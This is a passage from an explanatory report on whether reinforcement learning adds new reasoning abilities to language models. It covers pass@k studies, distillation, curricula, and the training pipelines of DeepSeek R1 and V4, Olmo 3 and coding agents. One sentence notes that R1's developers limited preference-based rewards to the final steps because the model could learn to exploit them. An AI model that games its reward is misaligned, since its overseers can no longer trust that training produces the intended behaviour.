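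Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems, those a model solved on fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one solution with valid reasoning. For the RL-trained model, it was 23 of 25.

Twelve of the 30 AIME problems were first removed because the base model could occasionally guess their answers without any reasoning. Of the remaining problems, the base model answered seven hard ones correctly. It had a valid solution for five of them and no valid solution for one, and the other was unclear. The RL-trained model had valid solutions for four of the six hard problems it answered correctly. The curves crossed in the same way on programming tests, which are much harder to pass by luck.

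Even the examples of correct reasoning are disputable. One AIME problem is to find how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of a set of items, given how many own each item, how many own exactly two, and how many own exactly three. In a solution printed as correct, the base model makes two failed attempts before choosing a valid formula. It then writes 1,924 where the total should be 2,024, and subtracts 805 where it should subtract 905. The errors cancel, and it gets the right answer, 73. A strict marker would reject this solution, though a lenient one could reasonably say the model had found the method.

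The team also measured how likely the base model was to write the RL-trained model's solutions. The base model gave them about as much probability per word as the more typical of its own solutions. This fits with RL making familiar reasoning more frequent, but the team checked only two AIME problems, with 16 solutions to each.

### Why distillation gave a different result

Yue and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on solutions written by its much stronger R1 model. This distilled model beat its base model at every number of attempts, whereas a version of the same base model trained with RL beat it only when the number of attempts was small. The researchers concluded that distillation, unlike RL as they tested it, can bring in new reasoning patterns from a teacher model.

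They attribute this to the huge number of things a language model could write. Most text that differs from the base model's usual output is nonsense, so it earns no reward and training makes it even rarer. Pretraining gives the model enough good attempts to learn from, but it also keeps most attempts close to what the model already does. Training on a stronger model's solutions avoids this problem because the student model doesn't have to find them itself.

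The distilled model had more help than the RL-trained model, because it got complete solutions from a better reasoner while the RL-trained model got only a mark for each answer. The comparison still shows that the base model could learn more than RL had taught it, and that examples were one way to teach it. Yue and colleagues don't treat the limit as permanent, and suggest better exploration, larger training runs and tasks in which a model acts repeatedly and sees the results.

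Researchers who start with existing base models can't control what those models were pretrained on. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) discusses experiments that avoided this problem by training models from scratch on chosen mixtures of open datasets. Across different model sizes and RL algorithms, RL concentrated the output on patterns that pretraining had already produced, and changing the pretraining mixture changed which patterns RL amplified. The experiments also showed that RL on simple questions can improve results on harder ones, so amplifying a pattern on one set of problems can help with another.

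### Teaching a model to combine skills

If RL can only make whole solutions more common, it shouldn't be able to teach a model to combine skills that it has never combined. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* with invented functions that change strings of letters. Suppose f reverses a string and g removes the first letter. To find g(f(TRAIN)), a model should turn TRAIN into NIART and then into IART. A model that knows each function may still be unable to apply one after the other.

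The team first taught a language model the separate functions by ordinary next-token training, then used RL on problems that combined them. The model learned to solve combinations it hadn't seen, including problems with more than two functions, which the RL training had not included. This ability also carried over to a different kind of task, provided the model already knew that task's separate skills. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

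Yuan and colleagues found that RL on the separate functions alone made the model excellent at each one but didn't teach it to combine them. The model had to practise on at least simple combinations to learn to combine functions.

They also object to using pass@k on ordinary benchmarks as evidence that RL adds nothing. If a base model already solves nearly everything when given enough attempts, RL can add little. This is a fair criticism of some of the results above, such as MATH500, where the base model's pass@256 was 96.2% and RL could have added at most 3.8 points. But it is less convincing for the competition problems, where the base model failed on about 31% after 256 attempts and RL still didn't help.

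Other researchers have found RL less effective at teaching models to combine skills. *OMEGA* (2025) introduced a set of mathematics problems to test this, training models by RL on separate skills and then testing them on problems that need two at once. The models often scored above 69% on the separate skills, but in almost all cases they failed to combine them. They did better when the two skills were closely related. On problems that called for a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

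These results are consistent with those of Yuan and colleagues, who also found that practicing separate skills doesn't teach a model to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that RL on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that RL on separate skills may not prepare a model for combined tasks.

*Select and Improve* (2026) uses problems that chain together several calculations, each using the result of the one before. When SFT had included chains of two calculations, RL improved the model on chains of three to five. RL on those longer chains did not help when SFT had covered only separate calculations, even though the model could do every calculation involved.

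The length of the practice problems may explain some of the disagreement. Suppose a model can do every calculation but correctly carries a result into the next calculation only 1% of the time. It would solve 1% of two-part problems, which is enough for RL to learn from. A five-part problem requires carrying results forward correctly four times in a row, so the model would solve about one in 100 million. RL could therefore teach the skill if training started with short problems, but starting with long ones would produce almost no successes to learn from.

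### Applying RL during pretraining

*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* attributes sharpening partly to SFT. The copies it tested, described earlier, came from pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens. The researchers trained each copy in several ways, including RL alone, SFT alone and SFT followed by RL, and then allowed it up to 32 attempts at each GSM8K problem.

RL alone raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When SFT came first, pass@32 rose sharply during SFT and then fell slightly during RL, while pass@1 kept rising. The researchers suggest that if a model has already seen solutions to the training problems, RL mostly refines them, whereas a model that hasn't seen them has to find its own.

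But RL alone and SFT followed by RL ended at about the same pass@32. Whichever stage came first added most of the newly solvable problems. Both models could solve much the same range of problems by the end, so calling one route expansion and the other sharpening describes only the last step of each.

The explanation also can't account for all of the results from Yue and colleagues. Their mathematics models went from pretraining to RL without SFT, and pass@k at large k still didn't improve. Full-scale pretraining had given those models far more solutions to draw on before RL began. The models were also allowed many more attempts per problem. Some of the base and RL curves crossed only after a hundred attempts, so a test that stopped at 32 would have appeared to show RL adding abilities.

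More varied demonstrations did better still. The main SFT runs used one solution per problem, but the dataset contained about 23 on average. SFT on all of them let the model solve more problems within 8 or 32 attempts (pass@8 and pass@32) than either RL alone or SFT on one solution followed by RL.

The researchers also combined the two methods by averaging an RL update and an SFT update at every step. This gave the best pass@32 of any method that used one solution per problem, for every saved copy they tested, although pass@1 was lower than with RL or SFT alone. The SFT updates supply reasoning that the model rarely produces by itself, so the result is another sign that demonstrations and RL contribute different things.

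When reinforcement learning started from copies of the model trained on fewer than 10 billion tokens, some runs failed depending on the random seed. The main results include only runs that worked. At 4 billion tokens, one failed run hardly improved pass@1 and made pass@32 worse, although its reward during training looked almost identical to that of a successful run.

The results were also weaker on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. RL alone still improved the model, but it stayed behind SFT followed by RL throughout pretraining. Increasing the model's size to 4 billion parameters raised its scores before and after RL, but the gain from RL was no larger than for the small model. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the small model's pretraining made the gain from RL much larger, and RL alone then matched SFT.

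Some of that added text was solutions to MATH-style problems, written as conversations or short programs. The model could therefore do without demonstrations during SFT partly because it had already seen similar ones in pretraining. More attempts during RL did not substitute for such demonstrations. In a separate experiment on GSM8K-style problems, 64 attempts per problem produced about the same final scores as 5, even on a training set of problems the model rarely solved.

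### Helping the model with the hardest problems

A model trained with ordinary RL learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to fix this with a small amount of help on hard problems. They gave the model 256 attempts at each training problem and sorted the problems by how soon it solved them. From those it solved only after more than 32 attempts, or not at all, they picked 20 near the limit of what it could do. They trained the model by SFT on a teacher's worked solutions to these 20, then by RL on a range of problems chosen for their difficulty. They repeated the whole process three times, measuring the model again each time.

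The tests covered five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on MATH500 and two years of the AIME. Averaged over the models and tests, this curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a starting model had failed a problem after 256 attempts, the trained model solved 226. Total failures fell only to 350, so the trained models must also have failed in 38 cases where the starting models had succeeded.

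The counts don't entirely match the benchmark scores. For one of the five models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the scores imply about 53 unsolved problems before training, but the count is 86. The improvement in average pass@256 is probably the safer figure.

Three of the five starting models also scored strangely low on the 2025 AIME, between 10% and 20%. Random guessing would get about 23% with 256 attempts at each problem. Many of the models' attempts must have repeated the same wrong answers or failed to give a readable one. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning to finish and present an answer rather than from learning new mathematics.

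The effects of ordinary RL also varied far more than the average suggests. It cut the Llama model's pass@256 on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4%, but raised Qwen3-8B's on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7%, more than the curriculum did. RL without a teacher can evidently expand the range of problems a model solves in some of these tests, although the low starting score makes the Qwen result hard to interpret.

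On balance, the study supports the view that RL combined with a few well-chosen demonstrations can expand a model's abilities. It doesn't show that RL alone can do this, because the model imitated worked solutions before each round of RL.

ProRL, a 2025 project by Liu, Diao and others, challenges the results from Yue and colleagues more directly because it ran RL for much longer. Cai and colleagues cite it for finding that longer, carefully controlled RL can expand the range of problems a model solves. Yue and colleagues had left open whether a model trained for longer would eventually beat the base model, and their own longer run reused the same 2,000 problems. Both findings can be true if prolonged training expands that range only with broad data and safeguards against the model's output becoming too uniform.

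### What the model can do before RL

RL may work best on problems slightly harder than those a model can reliably solve, which would reconcile several of these results. Zhang, Neubig and Yue tested this idea in a controlled setting, varying pretraining, mid-training and RL together. According to Qu, they found that gains from RL depended strongly on whether the target problems were near the limit of what the model could already do. They also found that using part of a fixed amount of compute for mid-training could greatly improve how well the later RL generalized to new problems.

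Qu proposes measuring two things to predict what RL will do. One is how often the model already produces complete solutions, which is its effective support. The other is whether it can carry out each step of a solution when someone tells it which step to do. This gives three situations:

- The model can do the steps and sometimes produces whole solutions. RL should mostly make those solutions more frequent.
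- The model can do the steps but almost never puts them together. RL can add new combinations if it finds some successes to start from.
- The model can't do some of the steps. It probably needs more training on examples before RL can help.

To test this, Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 48213 becomes 82134. The other adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum, so 82134 becomes 12134. Each problem required two to four steps and included both operations. The model got a reward only if every step was right.

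Three small models first learned the operations separately. Some versions then trained on 100 or 300 examples that combined the operations. Qu measured each version with 64 attempts at each of 150 new problems, then gave every version the same RL training. The table shows pass@1 and pass@64, with the results after RL averaged over three runs.

| Model | Examples combining both operations | Before RL, pass@1 / pass@64 | After RL, pass@1 / pass@64 |
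|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% / 18.0% | 45.2% / 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1% / 89.3% | 98.8% / 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 4.6% / 7.3% | 31.1% / 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 19.2% / 53.3% | 86.8% / 97.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% / 0% | 47.6% / 50.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 54.8% / 63.3% | 97.9% / 99.1% |
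| Gemma-3-1B | 300 | 96.0% / 98.7% | 98.9% / 99.8% |

The same RL training on the same task affected Qwen3-1.7B differently depending on how many examples of combined operations it had seen first. With none, it could do each operation perfectly but never combined them correctly, and RL did not improve it. After 100 examples, it solved 6.4% of problems on a single attempt, and RL raised that to 45.2%. RL also raised the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) by 30 points, which counts as expanding its abilities. After 300 examples, it could already solve most of the problems, so RL mainly made it more reliable.

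After RL, extra attempts hardly helped the versions that had seen 100 examples. Qwen3-1.7B's score rose only from 45.2% with one attempt to 48.2% with 64, so it solved most problems either almost every time or almost never. RL had both expanded the range of solvable problems and reduced the variety of answers.

Gemma seems to break the pattern, because it went from no successes to 47.6% without seeing any combined examples. Qu went back to the training logs and found that before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If each of the six had one correct attempt, the success rate was about one in 21,000. At that rate, all 9,600 attempts in the test would fail about 64% of the time, so the zero in the table isn't surprising. A very low initial success rate was enough for Gemma to improve with RL, but the test was too small to detect it reliably.

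Being able to do each step separately mattered less than the theory suggests. Some other versions were trained on only the first operation and then on 300 combined examples. After this training, Qwen2.5-1.5B got the second operation right only 1% of the time when asked to do it alone, but it solved 9.3% of the combined problems within 64 attempts. RL raised that to 55.1%. The model had evidently learned to use the operation within a longer solution without being able to do it on its own. Qu accepts that the experiments don't show that testing the steps separately predicts anything beyond what testing complete solutions already does.

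The proposal still fits much of the earlier evidence. Most of the models Yue and colleagues tested could already solve many of the problems given enough attempts, so RL mainly made them more reliable. Yuan and colleagues started with a model that had the separate skills and used RL to train it on combinations short enough to learn from. The model in *Select and Improve* also had the separate skills, but it faced longer chains and made no progress without examples. Cai and colleagues' worked solutions helped some models make progress on problems where ordinary RL had no successes to reward. Gandhi and colleagues' primed Llama, described earlier, also fits the proposal.

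However, the proposal doesn't explain why models sometimes lose the ability to solve problems they could solve before RL. It can also seem to explain any result if someone decides which situation a model was in after seeing the result. Qu therefore recommends measuring the model before RL, but doesn't yet have a principled way to choose the cutoffs between situations. Qu also found the reason for Gemma's success only after seeing that it had succeeded.

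The experiments are also far simpler than most of what people want models to do. The two operations have exact rules, and a program can check every step. A difficult theorem may have many possible proofs that use different skills, and nobody may know in advance which ones. One proposed measurement could still help in such cases. Researchers would give the model the beginning of a correct solution and measure how often it completes the rest. If its success rate jumps when it is given the first few steps, it could probably already do the rest but not begin.

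### Finite samples and small models

Whether a result counts as expansion depends partly on how many attempts the researchers allow. If RL raises a model's chance of solving a problem from one in 10,000 to one in two, the ability will usually look new in a test with 256 attempts, but a test with 100,000 will show that the base model could already solve the problem. Wu and colleagues' test with thousands of attempts, described earlier, is stricter than most, but no finite number of attempts can prove that the base model had no chance of finding a solution.

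The difference between those two chances matters a great deal to someone using the model. It also matters for longer tasks, because a model that becomes more reliable at each step can complete tasks it almost never completed before, as in the 20-step example earlier. RL would then have expanded what the model can do on the complete task, even though it only sharpened the model on the individual steps.

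Test conditions can also bias the comparison in either direction. Yue and colleagues gave base models no worked examples, so the models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical answers. This probably made the base models look worse than they were, while lucky guesses probably made them look better. Cai and colleagues cite other researchers who checked the reasoning as well as the answer and reached a more favourable view of RL. Counting sound solutions is a better test than counting correct final answers, but marking thousands of solutions is far more work.

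The evidence also comes from models much smaller than the most capable ones. The largest model in these comparisons has 32 billion parameters, and the controlled experiments on combining operations and on RL during pretraining used models with 1 to 4 billion. In most of the tests, the model gave one answer and received one mark. Larger models may know more of the necessary steps, and a model that can run code or search for information gets feedback that pretraining didn't supply. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* calls testing its findings at the largest scale essential future work. Outside researchers mostly can't run such tests, because they need to sample from the base model, and companies with closed models rarely release one.

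## What training pipelines have dropped and what they have kept

In the training pipelines that developers have described in detail, people no longer write most of the worked solutions that reasoning models learn from. They still supply most of the pretraining text and many of the problems and reference answers, and they edit and check some of what models write. These pipelines also train much larger models than those in the controlled experiments, which had at most 32 billion parameters.

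DeepSeek trained two models from the same 671-billion-parameter base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. It trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone and R1 with example solutions as well, so the differences between the two models suggest what the examples contributed.

### What R1-Zero was rewarded for

*DeepSeek-R1* describes training R1-Zero with two equally weighted rewards. For the accuracy reward, a program compared the model's final answer with a reference answer or ran its code against test cases. The model earned the format reward by putting its reasoning between a pair of tags. Neither reward depended on how the model reasoned or whether a person could follow the reasoning.

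R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. Scores jumped after 8,200 steps, when the developers doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens. By the end, the model scored 77.9% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per problem, and 86.7% when the developers used the most common of its 16 answers to each problem. Both scores are well above the average for human contestants.

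R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one solution. The model was also narrow. It ranked above 80% of contestants on the programming site Codeforces but scored 12.2% on Aider-Polyglot, a test of editing code in several languages, and 46.6% on IF-Eval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions such as a word limit.

### How R1 used example solutions

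R1's developers fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand example solutions, called cold-start data, before any reinforcement learning. Most of the content came from R1-Zero, which attempted thousands of problems several times each. The developers kept the attempts that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style. A language model used these rewrites as a guide for rewriting the rest, and people checked the results.

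The developers say they made the model's reasoning read like a person thinking aloud mainly for the product, because users find that style more engaging. They also warn that it may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

Imitating the few thousand cold-start solutions raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%. This was about 70% of the improvement R1-Zero had made from the same starting point over millions of attempts. Once reinforcement learning had found the reasoning, imitation could pass it on with little training. People had contributed the style of the examples rather than the solutions.

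R1 then went through three more stages:

- A round of reinforcement learning used the same kind of rewards as R1-Zero, plus one for the share of words in the intended language. The language reward slightly lowered performance, but the developers kept it because it made the reasoning easier to read.
- A second round of SFT used about 805,000 examples. About 600,000 were reasoning examples, which the developers got by sampling from the model after its first round of reinforcement learning and keeping the correct answers. The other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions, and partly reused the data for an earlier chat model, DeepSeek-V3.
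- A final round of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps. It added reward models for helpfulness and safety, though the developers used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps, because the model could learn to exploit them.

The table gives scores after each stage. CNMO is a Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad, and ArenaHard uses a GPT-4 model to judge answers to open-ended requests.

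| Model | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | IF-Eval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 46.6% | 53.6% |
| R1 after cold-start SFT | 59.0% | 58.0% | 71.7% | 77.0% |
| R1 after first reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 73.9% | 72.0% | 73.2% |
| R1 after second SFT | 78.1% | 77.3% | 78.1% | 75.6% |
| R1, final | 79.8% | 78.8% | 83.3% | 92.3% |

The finished R1 is much better than R1-Zero at following instructions and answering open-ended requests. In competition mathematics, it leads by only about half a problem out of 30 on the AIME and trails by 9 points on CNMO. It also scores lower on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with 71.5% against R1-Zero's 75.8%. A model trained without SFT could therefore match or beat one trained with it on some of the hardest reasoning tests, which favours the starting-point view. But the two models also differed in their rewards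 and length of training, so the SFT examples may not be why R1 scored lower on CNMO and GPQA.

### The people behind R1's rewards

R1's reinforcement learning used far more human work than one would guess from its example solutions. The mathematics set had 26,000 exam and competition problems, up to international olympiad level, with reference answers. The developers left out proofs because they are hard to check automatically. The programming set included 17,000 contest problems and 8,000 bugs from real GitHub projects.

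Competition sites keep many of their test cases private, so R1's developers had a model write new ones. They ran old contest submissions against these tests, threw out any test that a correct program failed, and chose from the rest tests that caught mistakes in incorrect programs. The verifier therefore depended on contestants' programs, though R1 did not have to imitate them.

People did less of the ranking. To train the helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek-V3 compared 66,000 pairs of answers, judging each pair four times with the answers in shuffled order. The developers kept only pairs whose average scores clearly differed. But for tasks without a reliable reward, they still used human annotation to create supervised fine-tuning data and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

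### What the base models had already read

A model trained without SFT may still have seen worked reasoning during pretraining. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* says the developers pretrained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books and deliberately added no synthetic data. But some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. The developers also say the base model had seen "a significant volume of reasoning trace data" in mathematical and programming text. They don't say how much of that data came from models, and outsiders can't check because the data isn't public.

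Ettinger and colleagues built Olmo 3 RL-Zero to study this question with public data. They applied reinforcement learning directly to their 7-billion-parameter base model. They trained the mathematics version on 13,300 problems, after removing any that overlapped with the evaluation questions or the base model's training data. They also removed problems that the base model answered correctly in all eight attempts.

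The model's AIME scores rose sharply in the first few hundred training steps and then slowly. The share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts also rose, and the researchers concluded that training had pushed the model beyond its initial capabilities. That conclusion is a little strong, because results from Yue and colleagues suggest that 32 attempts can be too few to show what a base model could already do.

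The researchers also checked whether the base model had memorised the test questions. If a model has memorised them, almost any reinforcement learning can make it produce the answers, and rewards unrelated to correctness may work as well as real ones. They therefore trained a copy of the model with random rewards. Its scores stayed flat or fell on every benchmark, so memorised answers probably don't explain the gains from real rewards.

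But this test can't detect worked reasoning about other problems, and Olmo's base model was trained on plenty of it. About 8.3 billion of the 100 billion tokens in its mid-training mix were reasoning traces, records of a model thinking through a problem step by step. They came from models including QwQ, Google's Gemini, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. One set was designed to teach habits such as backtracking and working backwards from the goal, partly because Gandhi and colleagues had found that these habits help reinforcement learning.

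These traces seem to have mattered. The team ran the same kind of training on two early versions of the base model with different mid-training data. The version with too little reasoning data never learned to write longer solutions and didn't backtrack or check its answers. The "zero" in RL-Zero therefore refers to the missing SFT stage. The model had already imitated millions of examples of the behaviour that SFT usually teaches earlier in its training.

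Even public data is hard to search thoroughly. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched Olmo's training text for contamination using embeddings, lists of numbers that let a computer compare passages by meaning. The search covered all of the SFT, preference and reinforcement learning data for one version of the model, but only 1% of the pretraining and mid-training text. If a test question has a single near-copy in the full text, a random 1% sample has a 1% chance of including it. Researchers can use such a sample to estimate how common contamination is, but not to rule it out for a particular question.

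### DeepSeek-V4 and what it leaves undisclosed

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a different way of combining examples and reinforcement learning. The developers trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, instead of taking one model through every stage. Each specialist started with SFT on examples from its area and then went through reinforcement learning with GRPO.

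The developers then trained a single student model on more than ten of these specialists. The student writes its own attempt, and at each token the training compares its probabilities with those of the specialists. The objective is to minimise

sum over specialists of w × KL(student, specialist)

where w is the weight given to a specialist and KL is the same measure of divergence as before, averaged over the student's own attempts. The student gets guidance in the situations its own choices lead to, much like a learner that trains on an expert's corrections. This stage replaced a round of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks that DeepSeek had used for its previous model.

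V4's developers also changed how they score answers that a rule or test can't check. Earlier pipelines trained a separate reward model on many human judgements. For V4, the model being trained also judges the attempts, using written criteria. Reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its judging. The developers say this needs "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", but they don't say how many.

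The table compares V4 with two earlier pipelines.

| | R1 (2025) | Olmo 3 Think 32B (2025) | V4-Pro (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books | About 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, papers and code | 33 trillion tokens, including web pages, code, mathematics and papers |
| Mid-training data | Crawled text in the last phase of pretraining, with no synthetic data added on purpose | 100 billion tokens, over half of them synthetic | Includes data on agent tasks; amount and origin undisclosed |
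| Example solutions | A few thousand for the cold start, then about 805,000, mostly model-written | About 2.25 million, with reasoning written by models | Separate sets for each specialist; number and origin undisclosed |
| Problems for reinforcement learning | 26,000 in mathematics, 25,000 in programming, plus science, logic and general requests | About 105,000, of which about 30,000 are mathematics | Number and origin undisclosed |
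| Verifiers | Answer matching, program tests and reward models | Answer matching for mathematics, with other checks for code, instructions and chat | Rules, program tests and the model itself as judge |

DeepSeek describes V4's SFT data only as high-quality and specific to each domain. People may have written it, or earlier DeepSeek models may have, as they did most of R1's, so the V4 report doesn't show whether human-written solutions have become less important since R1. But DeepSeek still began every specialist's training with SFT, more than a year after training R1-Zero without it.

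The amount of pretraining text more than doubled between R1 and V4-Pro. The developers filtered out web pages that programs had generated in bulk, to reduce the risk of machine-written text degrading the model. That filter favours human text, though it might miss a single model-written answer on an ordinary forum.

### Human work in the training of coding agents

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by running commands, reading the results and editing files. Ordinary pretraining text contains almost no records of agents doing this. Developers have begun to fill this gap in mid-training, largely with records that programmers produced while maintaining software.

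*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes such a mix at NVIDIA. About 41% of it comes from 12.1 million pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project that its maintainers have reviewed and accepted. An example can include the reported problem, the code before the change, the reviewers' discussion and the change itself. Another 20% is complete software repositories, and smaller parts are edit histories and system logs. The researchers also repeat some pretraining data so that the model doesn't lose its general abilities.

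A pull request is a demonstration because it records someone identifying a problem and fixing it. The longest training run used about 205 billion tokens of pull requests, whereas OpenAI's 40 contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts. Developers may commission far fewer demonstrations for SFT than they once did, but they have found a huge supply that people produced for other reasons.

Other developers do the same. Singhal and colleagues report that GLM-5, a Chinese model, was mid-trained on about 1.55 trillion tokens, including 160 billion tokens of software-engineering data built from roughly 10 million pairs of problems and pull requests. Qwen3-Coder-Next was trained on 600 billion tokens of data from complete repositories. Singhal and colleagues note that both models' developers explain little about how they put the data together.

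About 10% of NVIDIA's own mix consists of traces of AI agents at work. To see what these added, the researchers trained one copy of a 30-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of the full mix and another copy on 100 billion tokens without the traces. They then applied the same SFT to both copies and to a model with no mid-training. The two versions of SWE-bench below test whether a model can fix real software problems, and Terminal-Bench tests whether it can work at a command line.

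| Mid-training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 55.9% | 22.9% |
| Without agent traces | 60.5% | 57.1% | 18.5% |
| Full mix | 63.5% | 59.6% | 25.1% |

Most of the improvement depended on the agent traces. The other data, most of it human work, added about a point on the SWE-bench tests and may have lowered scores on Terminal-Bench, although the researchers call that benchmark noisy. A pull request shows the finished change and perhaps some discussion, but usually leaves out the failed commands and wrong turns. DeepSeek's developers criticized written solutions to mathematics problems for the same omission.

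The researchers kept the human data partly because it helped the model track changes to files and work with different agent software. They also worried that training mainly on traces would amount to a very long round of supervised fine-tuning, which other studies have found can reduce the gains from later reinforcement learning.

After SFT, models mid-trained on 500 billion tokens scored 3.8 points higher than the comparison models on SWE-bench Verified and 7.0 points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual. They also solved a larger share of problems within three attempts. Singhal and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the mid-trained models can solve new problems as well as being more reliable, but three attempts are too few to distinguish the two. The mid-trained models had also seen more data than the comparison models. The researchers say SFT alone was close to its limit by then, so more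 of it would probably not have closed the gap.

### When an agent can skip SFT

The value of training on examples before reinforcement learning depends on what the model can already do. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) argues that weaker base models need a lot of supervised fine-tuning before they succeed often enough on command-line tasks to learn from rewards, but that stronger models can skip it if they already know the commands and follow instructions well.

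They explain this by separating skills from behaviours. A skill is the ability to get one step right, such as writing a valid search command. A behaviour runs across several steps, such as looking around before acting or giving up on an approach that keeps failing. They think pretraining and SFT mainly supply the skills, while reinforcement learning mainly changes the behaviours that combine them. This explanation takes the account that Yuan and colleagues tested with string functions and extends it to agents.

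As evidence, the researchers tried to predict from the record of an attempt whether it had succeeded. They scored the predictions by how often a successful attempt ranked above a failed one, so guessing would score 0.5. Predictions from behaviours scored 0.74, and predictions from individual skills scored about 0.55. The score for behaviours was 0.64 after supervised fine-tuning and rose to 0.74 after reinforcement learning. These correlations don't establish that the behaviours caused the successes, because an agent may check its work more calmly when a task is already going well.

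If reinforcement learning mainly teaches behaviours, a faulty verifier could teach bad ones. Yao and colleagues examined a public collection of about 15,000 synthetic tasks for terminal agents and found problems in more than 60% of them, such as tests that were too weak or didn't match the instructions. They removed those tasks, along with any that GPT-5.4 failed twice, and penalised agents for getting stuck in loops. Fewer than 30% of the original tasks remained, but the average gain from reinforcement learning was roughly twice as large on one benchmark and 30% larger on another.

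In this kind of work, the tasks and many of the example solutions are synthetic, so people contribute little to either directly. A stronger model does some of the work people would otherwise do. For example, GPT-5.4 classified which tasks were solvable.

Robot developers have less existing data they can use. GitHub contains millions of records of the changes programmers made, but a video of someone folding a shirt doesn't record the motor commands a robot would need. OpenAI's researchers had the same problem with Minecraft videos. Robot developers commonly collect examples by having a person perform the task through the robot by remote control, so each demonstration takes someone's time.

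### Counting demonstrations behind a distilled model

Distillation makes the role of human demonstrations harder to see. When a student model learns from a teacher model's solutions, its developers can truthfully say that people wrote none of them, even though the teacher may have learned to write them from people or from another model that did.

Human demonstrations can influence a later model through a long chain of other models, even when nobody intends it. OpenAI's contractors wrote demonstrations for its early assistants. Web users posted answers from OpenAI's models, and some of these ended up in the pretraining text of DeepSeek-V3-Base. R1-Zero started from that model, and R1's cold-start data came from R1-Zero. Nobody can say how much of the contractors' influence survived these steps, but a count of human-written examples in R1's own SFT data would not include it.

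To count the demonstrations properly, researchers would need the training data of each teacher, and of each teacher's teachers. They would have to decide which pretraining documents count as demonstrations. A solved equation clearly does and a news story probably doesn't, but many documents contain both kinds of material. They would also have to avoid counting the same text more than once, for example when several of V4's specialists share a pretrained base. And they would need a way to count partial contributions, such as an annotator's edits to a solution that R1-Zero had found.

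For most models, this is impossible. Even Olmo, which is unusually open, learned from reasoning traces by GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, whose training data OpenAI hasn't published.

A better test of how much the demonstrations mattered is to remove some of them and train the model again, because a count wouldn't measure their effect. Repeating the whole process for each source of data would be very expensive, though. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, which would cost about $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

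They did run less compute-intensive tests on part of the process. In one, they repeated mid-training without the reasoning traces and example instructions, keeping the total amount of data the same. The base model's average on mathematics benchmarks was 43.1 without them and 48.7 with them. The difference measures what the examples added during mid-training, but not how much people contributed to the models that wrote many of them. Measuring that would require retraining those models too.

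## Can a model learn from data it made itself?

Programs and other models generated more than half of Olmo 3's mid-training data and the reasoning it copied during SFT. A developer could go further and repeatedly train a model on its own output, without any new human text. The usual objection is that a model can't learn anything new from its own output.

### The data-processing inequality

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, state the objection in terms of mutual information, written I(X; Y), which measures how many bits one thing reveals about another. Let X be what a model should learn, D its training data and Z the trained model. If training uses nothing except D and random numbers, then

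I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

This is the data-processing inequality. To prove it, write the information that D and Z together give about X in two ways:

I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D) = I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z)

The bar means "given". Training made Z from D alone, so someone who already has D learns nothing more about X from Z, and I(X; Z | D) is 0. Since I(X; D | Z) can't be negative, I(X; Z) can't exceed I(X; D).

Suppose a training set has a 90% chance of giving the right answer to a yes-or-no question, and a model copies that answer correctly 90% of the time. The training set carries 0.53 bits of information about the right answer. The model is right 82% of the time and carries 0.32 bits. A second model that learns from the first with the same copying accuracy is right about 76% of the time and carries 0.20 bits.

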